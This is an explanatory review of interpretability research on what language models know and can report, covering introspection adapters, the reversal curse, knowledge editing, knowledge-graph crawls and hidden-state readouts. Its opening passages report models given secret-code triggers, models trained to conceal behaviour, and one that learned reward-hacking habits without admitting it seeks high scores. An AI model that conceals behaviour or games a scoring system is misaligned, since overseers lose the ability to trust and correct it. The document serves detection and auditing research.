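If a model has learned something but doesn't report it, further training may help. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic when a prompt began with a secret code. They then trained a single adapter that made any copy it was added to name its topic. On 100 new topics, answers from Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. But an adapter trained to report the secret code failed on all 100 copies in each of five models. The researchers suggest that a model can name its topic by partly activating the behaviour, whereas to find the code it must work backwards from the mechanism that detects the code to the code itself.

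The adapter for topics was also almost useless for models trained on news stories. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results with larger models and more varied training. Their adapter helped an automated investigator identify the hidden behaviour in 59% of tests on models trained to conceal it, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described themselves correctly less than 10% of the time. With one, the rate rose from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion.

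The adapter seems mainly to bring out information the model already has. In Qwen3 14B, a rank-one adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, and one added vector more than doubled the rate achieved without an adapter. However, the adapters often reported behaviours that a model didn't have, and they were better at naming separate behaviours than the rule that connects them. One model had learned 52 habits that a flawed scoring system rewarded. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them but never stated that it was trying to get a high score.

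Other methods produce a description from hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. In one example, the trained model revealed the secret word in a guessing game. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the model answering the questions might reconstruct the text around a hidden state and answer from that, which makes such systems harder to evaluate. A correct answer would then show only that the hidden state contained the text.

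A natural language autoencoder, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, has two parts. One describes a hidden state h in ordinary English, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training makes the rebuilt state ĥ as close as possible to the original by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖²

This rewards descriptions that distinguish one state from another, but does not directly reward truth. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model ranked the correct description above descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the correct description with one to four false claims added, it ranked the correct one higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*,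 found that more training improved results on every test at first but could later make some worse. The tests included revealing knowledge the model had not expressed.

### What a correct definition proves

A correct definition is evidence that the model has learned a rule and not only a list of input-output pairs, because the list doesn't include a definition. The definition also shows that the model can state the rule. Researchers can check a function's definition by running it, which they can't do with a description of a hidden state.

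A model can follow a rule without being able to state it, as in the mixture task and the task with a hidden trigger. Failure to state a rule therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't learned it.

A model that defines the function correctly may also use different representations to state the rule and to compute outputs. It could have memorised the input-output pairs and separately associated the function's name with "multiply by 3 and add 2". Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that fine-tuning teaches models to associate concepts whether or not one causes the other, which leads to both correct and false inferences.

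The best evidence that models use a shared representation to compute a function and describe it is the vector that Wang and colleagues trained for 3x + 2. They trained it only to produce correct outputs, but adding it to Gemma's hidden state enabled the model both to compute the function and to describe it. A stricter test would replace this vector with the one for another function, such as x − 11, and check whether the outputs and the definition change together.

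## Does a stored relation survive rephrasing, reversal and inference?

A model that can compute the inverse of a function may still be unable to reverse a fact. A triple such as (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) doesn't depend on any particular sentence, so a model that has stored the triple should pass four tests that a model with only a memorised sentence pattern might fail.

| Test | What the model should do |
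|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Give the same answer to "Tom Cruise's mother is" and "The woman who gave birth to Tom Cruise is" |
| Inverse | Name Tom Cruise as Pfeiffer's child |
| Negation | Not answer "Pfeiffer" when asked who is not his mother |
| Entailment | Name Pfeiffer's mother as Cruise's grandmother |

### Rewording the question

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, introduced ParaRel, a benchmark with 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both be completed with the television network Showtime. The researchers tested BERT and similar models, which fill in blanks, and defined consistency as the share of pattern pairs that get matching answers for the same fact. A model that answers "Paris", "Paris" and "Rome" to three phrasings is consistent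 on one pair out of three.

Consistency is different from accuracy, as two invented models show.

| Capital of | Model A, first wording | Model A, second wording | Model B, either wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Lyon | Paris |
| Italy | Rome | Milan | Paris |
| Spain | Barcelona | Madrid | Paris |
| Norway | Bergen | Oslo | Paris |

Model A is 50% accurate with each wording but never consistent, while Model B is always consistent but only 25% accurate. The largest BERT model was right 48.1% of the time with the standard pattern, and its consistency was 61.1%. It answered correctly with every pattern for only 29.5% of facts. It chose only among possible objects of the relation, which made the test easier.

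Newer models have the same problem. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions, with random sampling switched off so that only the wording could change the answer. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and an average of 37.4% across all wordings. It answered 49.2% of the questions correctly in at least one paraphrase, but only 25.0% in all of them. The average stays close to the original score because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

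The paper also reports that rewording changed the outcome for up to 23% of questions. For factual questions, this figure includes switches from a wrong answer to "I don't know", so it overstates how often models gain or lose a correct answer. Larger models were more consistent, as were models that wrote out their reasoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, written reasoning raised the share of questions that Qwen3 32B answered correctly in every wording from 44.1% to 69.8%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, across paraphrases, models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions.

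### Reversing a relation

Researchers often describe the inverse test as going from "A is B" to "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this shorthand can mislead, because swapping the two terms doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, "cats are mammals" doesn't imply that mammals are cats. A proper test has to name the inverse relation, such as child-of for parent-of.

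In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One group of 30 facts put the name first, and another group of 30 put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly after fine-tuning.

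| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question gave the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Training on facts about other celebrities in both orders didn't help, and neither did using a much larger dataset.

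The researchers also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, they then asked for the parent's child, and GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because GPT-4's training data are not public. Training might also have taught GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

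### Why the order matters

A model that learns to predict the next token from "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is trained to increase

log P(name) + log P(description | name)

The second term rewards the model for predicting the description from the name, so training can add the description to the facts that enrichment supplies at "Barrington". Nothing rewards it for predicting the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it.

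The associative memory of Nichani and colleagues shows the same asymmetry. It stores a name and its description as u_y e_x^T, so multiplying by the name's input vector, e_x, retrieves the description's output vector, u_y. The description's input vector, e_y, is nearly orthogonal to e_x, so multiplying by it returns almost nothing. Retrieving the name from the description would require a second entry, u_x e_y^T.

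The problem disappears when the fact is in the prompt, because the model doesn't need to retrieve the name or the description from its weights. Attention heads can find the description in the text and copy the name bound to it. Similarly, models told that Ann loves ale can answer both "What does Ann love?" and "Who loves ale?".

### Training a model to reverse facts

One remedy is to add the missing direction to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained normally with the same amount of computation. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning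 data in a different way, which raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%.

Another remedy is to change what the model is trained to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such training teaches a model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on texts that gave a fact with one part hidden, followed by the complete fact. The model then answered 45% of reversed questions about the invented celebrities correctly. Accuracy fell to 0% when the texts never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The hidden states for a fact and its inverse were also far apart, and a linear probe applied to the differences between hidden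 states couldn't distinguish these pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, although they can't rule out a non-linear link.

### Bilinear relations

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found that some small transformers can learn inverse relations from ordinary next-token prediction. They trained networks from scratch on 1,000 invented families, using eight relations such as husband, son and mother. For half the families, they left out every fact about who someone's mother or father was. The networks could infer the missing facts from the remaining ones, such as who someone's son was.

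All the networks learned the training data perfectly, but their success on the missing facts depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. They did badly with little weight decay, and with more, some got nearly every missing fact right while others still failed, depending on the random start.

The researchers then tested three ways of decoding relations from the hidden states: a linear relational embedding (LRE), a translation, and a bilinear form. The bilinear form gives each pair of people a score,

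f_r(s, o) = s^T M_r o

where s and o are the hidden states for the subject and object, and M_r is a matrix for the relation. The score should be 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. Because the score is a single number, transposing the whole expression doesn't change it:

s^T M_r o = o^T M_r^T s

The transposed matrix therefore gives the pair (o, s) the same score that the original matrix gives (s, o), as the inverse relation requires. For example, let Emily be (1, 0) and her husband Julian be (0, 1), and let the matrix for "husband" have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). This matrix gives (Emily, Julian) a score of 1 and (Julian, Emily) a score of 0. Its transpose, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), gives (Julian, Emily) a score of 1, so it represents "wife".

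An LRE is harder to reverse because it maps each subject to one object. If two children have the same father, the map should give the same output for both, so no inverse can recover which child was the input. A bilinear form can instead give both child-father pairs a score of 1.

Multiplying the matrices can also chain relations. To find someone's father as their mother's husband, one can add up the evidence over every possible mother m:

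Σ (s^T M_mother m)(m^T M_husband o) = s^T M_mother (Σ m m^T) M_husband o

If the vectors for people are spread evenly in all directions, the sum in brackets is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The product of the two relation matrices then works as a matrix for "father".

In a network that had learned to infer the missing facts, the bilinear form identified the right person over 95% of the time in the middle layers. The transposed and multiplied matrices also worked well there. The LRE and the translation scored near or below the 33% expected from guessing within the family. In a network that had failed to learn the inverses, none of the three worked well. The comparison somewhat favours the bilinear form, because the researchers fitted it to labelled pairs among 1,250 people, while each LRE used ten examples (they also tried 100 and 500).

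These results don't necessarily conflict with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found. They probed for a constant difference between a fact and its inverse, which a bilinear form doesn't require. The two groups also studied different networks and hidden states. Kim and colleagues did not look for bilinear structure in large pretrained models.

### What else should change after an edit

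If a model connects related facts, changing one should change the others that depend on it. Kim and colleagues tested this by editing a model to give a woman a different husband, then checking whether the model also identified her as his wife and him as the father of her children. Networks with and without the bilinear structure learned the new husband, but only networks with the structure reliably updated the other facts. Across networks, the accuracy of the bilinear form correlated closely with how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). The researchers did not alter the bilinear structure itself, so this correlation does not establish that the structure causes edits to spread.

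Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test on pretrained models in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which the table illustrates with an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
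| Composition with facts about the object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Composition with another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Aliases | Prince Roger Nelson's sibling is Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Specificity | Prince's mother has not changed |

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, methods that change the weights averaged 38% to 66% across the criteria. On GPT-2 XL, the method of Meng and colleagues scored 26.5% for logical generalisation and about 38% for each type of composition. Edits transferred to aliases at least 86.8% of the time, perhaps partly because many aliases contain the same name.

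A model can fail a two-hop question even when the edit is complete, because it may answer through a direct link that bypasses the edited fact. But in most failures, the model gave a different wrong answer or wrote something like "unknown" instead of repeating its old answer.

Starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, worked better than editing the weights. In LLaMA 7B, it scored 29 points higher on average than the method of Meng and colleagues. As with reversal, the model uses a fact more flexibly when the fact is in the prompt than when it is stored in the weights.

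Later papers try to explain ripple effects by how models represent related facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes them mainly to correlations between facts in the hidden states. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates them to how similar two facts' gradients are, where a gradient is the direction in which training would change the weights to learn a fact. Researchers have continued to propose new editing methods for this problem, including the one in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

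### Negation

A model that strongly associates France with Paris might complete even "The capital of France is not" with "Paris". Elazar and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which models tended to complete a statement and its negation the same way, as with "Birds can" and "Birds cannot".

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested two skills needed to understand such sentences: finding the negating word, and finding the part of the sentence it negates, called its scope. They gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten examples of each task. The models found the negating word 62% and 64% of the time, slightly below a simple baseline at 65%. On scope, Qwen3-4B's score depended on how it had to answer. It scored 76% when it copied out the negated words, 33% when it gave only the last of them, and 0% when it marked every word with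 a 0 or 1.

The researchers also extracted function vectors and task vectors from the examples. Without examples in the prompt, the best vectors for finding the negating word recovered about 80% to 90% of the answers that the models got right with examples, compared with 0% to 50% for scope. A single vector may be poorly suited to an answer of several words, so the lower results for scope don't show that the models lack a representation of it. The study also used small models and didn't test whether they know which facts are false.

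### Missing from storage or hard to retrieve?

A model that fails one of these tests may not have stored the necessary facts, or may have stored them but failed to retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

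GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that such models couldn't otherwise recall, compared with 5% to 20% of facts that didn't count as stored. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from retrieval. The paper found no significant difference in overall scores between two styles of phrasing, but answers to individual questions could still have changed, as Faghih and colleagues found.

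For GPT-5, recall was 82.9% in the original direction and 74.0% in reverse. This gap is much smaller than in the experiment with invented celebrities, perhaps because real facts often appear in both orders in the training data. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the association in both directions and have trouble only with recall.

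However, a model that has stored a fact in only one direction could still answer a multiple-choice question that reverses it. If the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model could retrieve where each listed band first played. If it has stored the fact under "Oasis", it can choose the right answer without having stored anything under "Boardwalk". Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model generate candidate bands and then check them.

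Stronger evidence comes from controlling the training or changing the weights. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran an experiment in which they never hid the name, and the result suggests that the model fails because it has no entry for the reverse direction. Editing the weights can test whether two questions depend on the same stored fact. If an edit changes both answers, the questions probably share an entry, while a change to only one answer suggests separate entries.

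Researchers could test why a paraphrase fails by patching the subject's hidden state from a wording the model answers correctly into one it gets wrong. If the answer becomes correct, the model had stored the fact, but the second wording had disrupted the step that adds it to the subject's hidden state. If the answer doesn't change, the problem may come later, when attention heads extract the answer.

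## Can the relations be read out as a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph is a set of triples, each linking two concepts (the nodes) by a relation (a labelled edge). It records each fact once, however many ways there are to phrase it. A language model, by contrast, may give a fact when asked in one wording or direction but not in another. Researchers have still extracted graphs with tens of millions of triples from single models.

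For people to learn from a model by reading such a graph, the graph needs one node for each thing, which takes some work because many things share a name and many have several. Its relations can't come from a list written in advance, or people could only use it to answer questions that someone has already thought to ask. The edges need error rates. They should also come with evidence that the model uses them to produce its answers, since a model's output can differ from what its hidden states encode. For people to learn anything new, some of the edges have to represent facts that nobody knows yet.

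### Asking the model

The simplest way to get triples out of a model is to ask for them. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced a test called LAMA, which turns known facts into sentences with a missing word. A model's score depends on how highly it ranks the right word among a fixed set of candidates. People supply both the subject and the relation, so LAMA can show how much of an existing graph a model reproduces, but it can't add to that graph. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) notes that most early tests were also limited to entities with single-token names.

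*Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) describes a crawler that starts from an entity, has the model generate relations that apply to it, and then asks the model for the objects of those relations. The crawler collected fewer than 100 triples per starting entity, according to Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*.

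A project called GPTKB, which began with *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), crawls much further. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, collected 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. The latest version, GPTKB 2.0, takes its facts from GPT-5.1. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, started it from a single entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The choice hardly matters, because general knowledge is so densely connected that a crawl soon reaches central entities such as the United States. The crawl then repeats four steps:

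1. GPT-5.1 receives an entity's name and a short description, and lists triples about it.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether each object is an entity or a plain value. For example, 01099 is a plain value when it is a Dresden postcode, but an entity when it is the name of a band.
3. For each entity, the system finds the five existing nodes with the most similar names, and GPT-5-mini decides whether the entity is one of them. If the triple says that "Munich" is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, GPT-5-mini can tell that this is the film and not the city.
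4. If the entity seems new, GPT-5.1 writes a description of it, and GPT-5-mini compares this with any nodes that have exactly the same name. If none matches, the entity becomes a new node, and the crawl can ask about it in turn.

The crawl took 70 days and cost $6,992. It produced 38.4 million triples, 1.6 million entities and 207,633 relations. Only 15.8 million of the triples link two entities, and the rest link an entity to a plain value such as a date. The researchers checked samples of the results by hand.

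| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Triples that web pages support | 94.5% |
| Triples that web pages contradict | 2% |
| Entities that web pages confirm | 96% |
| Correct merges of mentions with the same name | 98% |
| Correct merges of mentions with different names | 91% |
| Correct merges of relations | 89% |
| Pairs of nodes with the same name that are different things | 100% |
| Nodes with no duplicate among the 20 most similar names | 95% |

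The 2% error rate comes from four false triples in a sample of 200, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 5%. At 2%, the whole graph would contain about 770,000 false triples, and nothing in it shows which triples are more likely to be false.

The descriptions matter to readers as well as to the crawler. In a companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), an automatic judge rated 92.8% of triples true when it saw the subject's description, but only 80% when it didn't. The triple "Steven Spielberg directed Munich", for instance, makes sense only if the reader knows that Munich is a film.

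Matching the names also removed many duplicates. If every name were a separate node, the graph would have 2.3 million entities and list 365 members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, while the eurozone actually has 21. Hu and colleagues attribute the excess to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments.

### Missing edges and repeated crawls

These checks measure whether the edges in the graph are right, not how many are missing. Ghosh and colleagues looked for gaps in version 1.5 using symmetric relations. If the graph lists Ann as Ben's sibling, for example, it should also list Ben as Ann's. Only 23% of the sibling triples and 16% of the spouse triples had the reverse triple in the graph.

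To check whether the crawl had left out the right questions, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the right name 9% of the time, no name 13% of the time, and a made-up name otherwise. Many of the gaps therefore seem to come from the model rather than the crawl, as the reversal curse would predict.

A second crawl of the same model also gives a different graph. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran ten small crawls of GPT-4.1-mini, with identical settings, on each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index. The crawls on a topic were similar in size, but the Jaccard index for their entity names averaged only 0.33 for Babylon and 0.51 for the companies. For two crawls of equal size, this means about half to two thirds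 of the names in one also appear in the other. Some of the differences are only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". Well-known entities recurred more reliably than obscure ones, which is a problem for anyone using crawls to find unfamiliar facts.

Some crawls didn't finish. When the topic was ancient Babylon, GPT-4.1-mini finished in about three hours with some 1,700 entities, but Llama 4 Scout was still running after 96 hours and had reached 440,000, including Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. GPT-4.1-mini also failed to finish when the prompts were in Italian, German or French, because it kept producing slightly different names for the same things.

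### Decoding the hidden states

A crawl records a model's outputs, so it can't show how the model arrives at an answer. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) proposed using a model to decode its own hidden states. For example, they run the model on a text that mentions the United States and save the state at "States". They then run it on "The largest city in X", replace the state at "X" with the saved one, and check whether the model continues with "New York City".

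Patchscopes needs no training and can give answers of any length. In GPT-J, it recovered the CEO of a company 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a linear probe. Affine maps had also failed almost completely on this relation. Patchscopes can do better because the saved state passes through the model's own non-linear layers. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that those layers can also look up new information, so the saved state might contain only the company's identity. The scoring was also generous, since an answer counted if it appeared within 20 tokens after patching at any layer.

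*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared Patchscopes with prompting the model directly. On six relations in Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes averaged 38% and direct prompting averaged 64%. The Patchscopes average is lowered by including states from very early layers, but the comparison shows that a method can pass these tests without access to hidden states. The paper also tested cases where the decoding model could supply facts that the model under study could not. The decoding model often supplied those facts itself, so a triple obtained this way may come from the decoding model instead of the model under study.

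Patchscopes is more informative about which entity a state represents. When Vicuna 13B, an open model, processed "Diana, Princess of Wales", the states at "Wales" produced descriptions of a country in the first three layers, of a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and of Diana herself by layer 6. Asking the model about Diana would not reveal these stages. The same test could show whether a model confuses Rolf Thommessen with the law firm that shares his surname.

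### The Jacobian lens

Patchscopes still needs a person to write the prompt. The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), looks for concepts without naming a relation. It uses the same kind of slopes as a linear relational embedding. For each layer l, the researchers measure how a small change in the hidden state at token t affects the final hidden state at that token and at each later token t′. They average the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

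J_l = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Multiplying a hidden state by J_l and applying the output layer ranks the words that the state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

The lens can reveal concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and in the middle layers the lens shows "spider". To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers exchanged it for another. Suppose a hidden state has a component of 5 along the vector for "spider", v_s, and 1 along the vector for "ant", v_a. Exchanging the two components gives

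h′ = h − 4v_s + 4v_a

and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. After this kind of exchange, the model answered "6". Across 50 two-hop questions, exchanging the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

The lens shows which concepts are active but not how they are linked. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", a person has to work out that the spider has the legs and that there are eight of them. The lens can name only concepts whose names are a single token. Its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its output from later layers.

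A concept can also be missing from the lens while the model is using it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the prompt asked about the length of a line. Other concepts are visible in the lens but affect only some tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a question about a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When they made the same replacement and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

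### One edge by both routes

In a crawl, GPT-5.1 would receive the name "France" with a description and might include (France, capital, Paris) in its list of triples. GPT-5-mini would then have to link "Paris" to the city rather than the Trojan prince. In a test crawl on ancient Babylon, a version without this step confused the two. The result is a readable edge with both ends identified, but it shows only that GPT-5.1 states the fact when asked about France. The model might still fail to name France when asked about Paris, and its hidden states might not match its output.

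With Patchscopes, a researcher would save the state at "France" from an unrelated sentence and insert it at X in "The capital of X is". If the model continued with "Paris", the state must have identified France well enough for the remaining layers to find its capital. The result wouldn't show whether the state already contained "Paris".

Anthropic's researchers used the Jacobian lens to swap "France" for "China" in several prompts. Sonnet 4.5 then gave China's capital, language and continent, so several relations must use the same representation of the country. The results were less consistent in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, where 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the size of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers, which were only weakly present in the lens.

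These exchanges test the node for France, not the edge to Paris. Testing the edge alone would require a change that gives France a new capital but leaves its language and continent unchanged. The RippleEdits benchmark applies a similar standard to edits of a model's weights.

The table compares the methods, including the attribute lens, which decodes one chosen relation at a time.

| Method | Nodes | Relations | Error rate | Evidence that the model uses them |
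|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | People choose them | People choose them | Known for each test | None |
| GPTKB 2.0 | The crawl finds them | The model names them | About 2% false on average | None |
| Patchscopes | People choose them | People write a prompt for each | Varies widely by relation | Weak, because later layers can add the answer |
| Jacobian lens | It finds those with one-token names | None | No edges to score | Exchanges often change the answer |
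| Attribute lens | People choose them | People choose them | Known for each relation | Edits change the answer for many relations |

Propositional probes produce complete triples from hidden states, but only about the text in the prompt and only for a few types of attribute fixed in advance.

No method in the table supplies everything a usable graph needs, but the methods could be combined. A crawl could propose the edges, and researchers could then test a sample of them by intervening on the model's hidden states. Intervening requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for GPT-5.1. Small crawls of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, finished, so researchers could do both steps on that model.

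### What doesn't fit in a graph

Even a complete and accurate crawl might misdescribe the model, because a graph treats each relation as separate from its subjects. Many affine maps seem to extract a general property of the subject, such as an associated country, so edges with different labels, such as birthplace and nationality, might come from the same internal signal. This matters for predicting which answers will change together after an edit, but not for finding out what the model would say.

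Prompt wording is a problem for any graph, since an edge is either present or absent while a model's answer may depend on the phrasing. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* acknowledges that its results depend on the prompt, and treats the graph as a lower bound on what the model knows. One could instead score each edge by how many phrasings produce it, but that would multiply the number of queries in the crawl.

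Names that span several tokens are a problem mainly for methods that decode hidden states. The Jacobian lens shows "prompt injection" as two unrelated words, and tests of affine maps can count "University" alone as a correct answer. Crawling avoids this problem because the model writes out the whole name.

Models compute some facts only when they need them. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 works through 21 and 42 to reach 49, and the Jacobian lens shows the three numbers becoming prominent in that order. Listing every possible sum as a triple would never end, and the list would not show the rule that produces them. GPTKB 2.0 has a related difficulty with facts that involve more than two things. To record that Chemnitz is 75 km from Dresden, the model it was built from invented a relation called "distanceToDresden". Relations like this are part of the reason the graph has over 200,000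 of them. Database designers usually solve this problem by making the measurement or event its own node, so the flaw is in this graph's format and could be fixed.

The hardest objection to answer is that some relations may have no name. A crawl can return only what the model can put into words, and the Jacobian lens can show only words in the vocabulary. When the lens produces tokens that make no sense, the researchers can't tell whether they are noise or a concept without a one-token name. If a model has learned a regularity that people have never noticed, there may well be no word for it, so these methods would probably miss it. This is a serious limitation for microscope AI, which aims to learn such regularities from a model.

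### Auditing and discovery

Researchers can use even a partial graph to answer questions that the model can't answer about itself. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities, it guessed Chinese, but version 1.5 of GPTKB contains more than three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones. The graph is also useful for checking a developer's claims. OpenAI says that GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, and the monthly number of deaths recorded in the graph for 2024 drops sharply around then.

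Of 50 triples that Ghosh and colleagues couldn't verify, 32 had a real subject but the wrong object, usually one connected to the right answer. Someone auditing such a graph should therefore doubt the specific details more than the existence of the subjects.

Counts from a graph need careful interpretation, however. GPTKB 1.5 labels more people as female than male (196,000 to 168,000), while GPTKB 2.0 has about twice as many men as women (70,000 to 34,000). The underlying models differ, but so do the crawling methods and the people each crawl reached. GPTKB 1.5 gives a gender for only about 22% of people, so the totals may depend more on when a model's output includes gender than on which people the model has information about.

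There is less evidence that the graph can reveal new knowledge. In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, a large public database that volunteers maintain. Hu and colleagues could confirm about 90% of these missing entities from web pages. The graph could therefore be a source of additions to Wikidata, but someone already knows about the entities that have web pages, and experts probably do too.

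The checking method also couldn't confirm correct facts that nobody had published, because the researchers counted a triple as true only if a web page supported it. At best, they would rate such a fact plausible, meaning that web pages were consistent with it but didn't state it. They rated 2.5% of the triples they checked as plausible, which would be nearly a million triples in the whole graph. Many are probably trivial or wrong, but specialists could test a sample from their own field against new evidence.

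Models that process scientific data might offer better candidates. In one example from Anthropic's researchers, Sonnet 4.5 received only a protein's sequence, and the Jacobian lens showed words for its biological function. If a readout did this for a protein of unknown function, it would give biologists a specific hypothesis to test.
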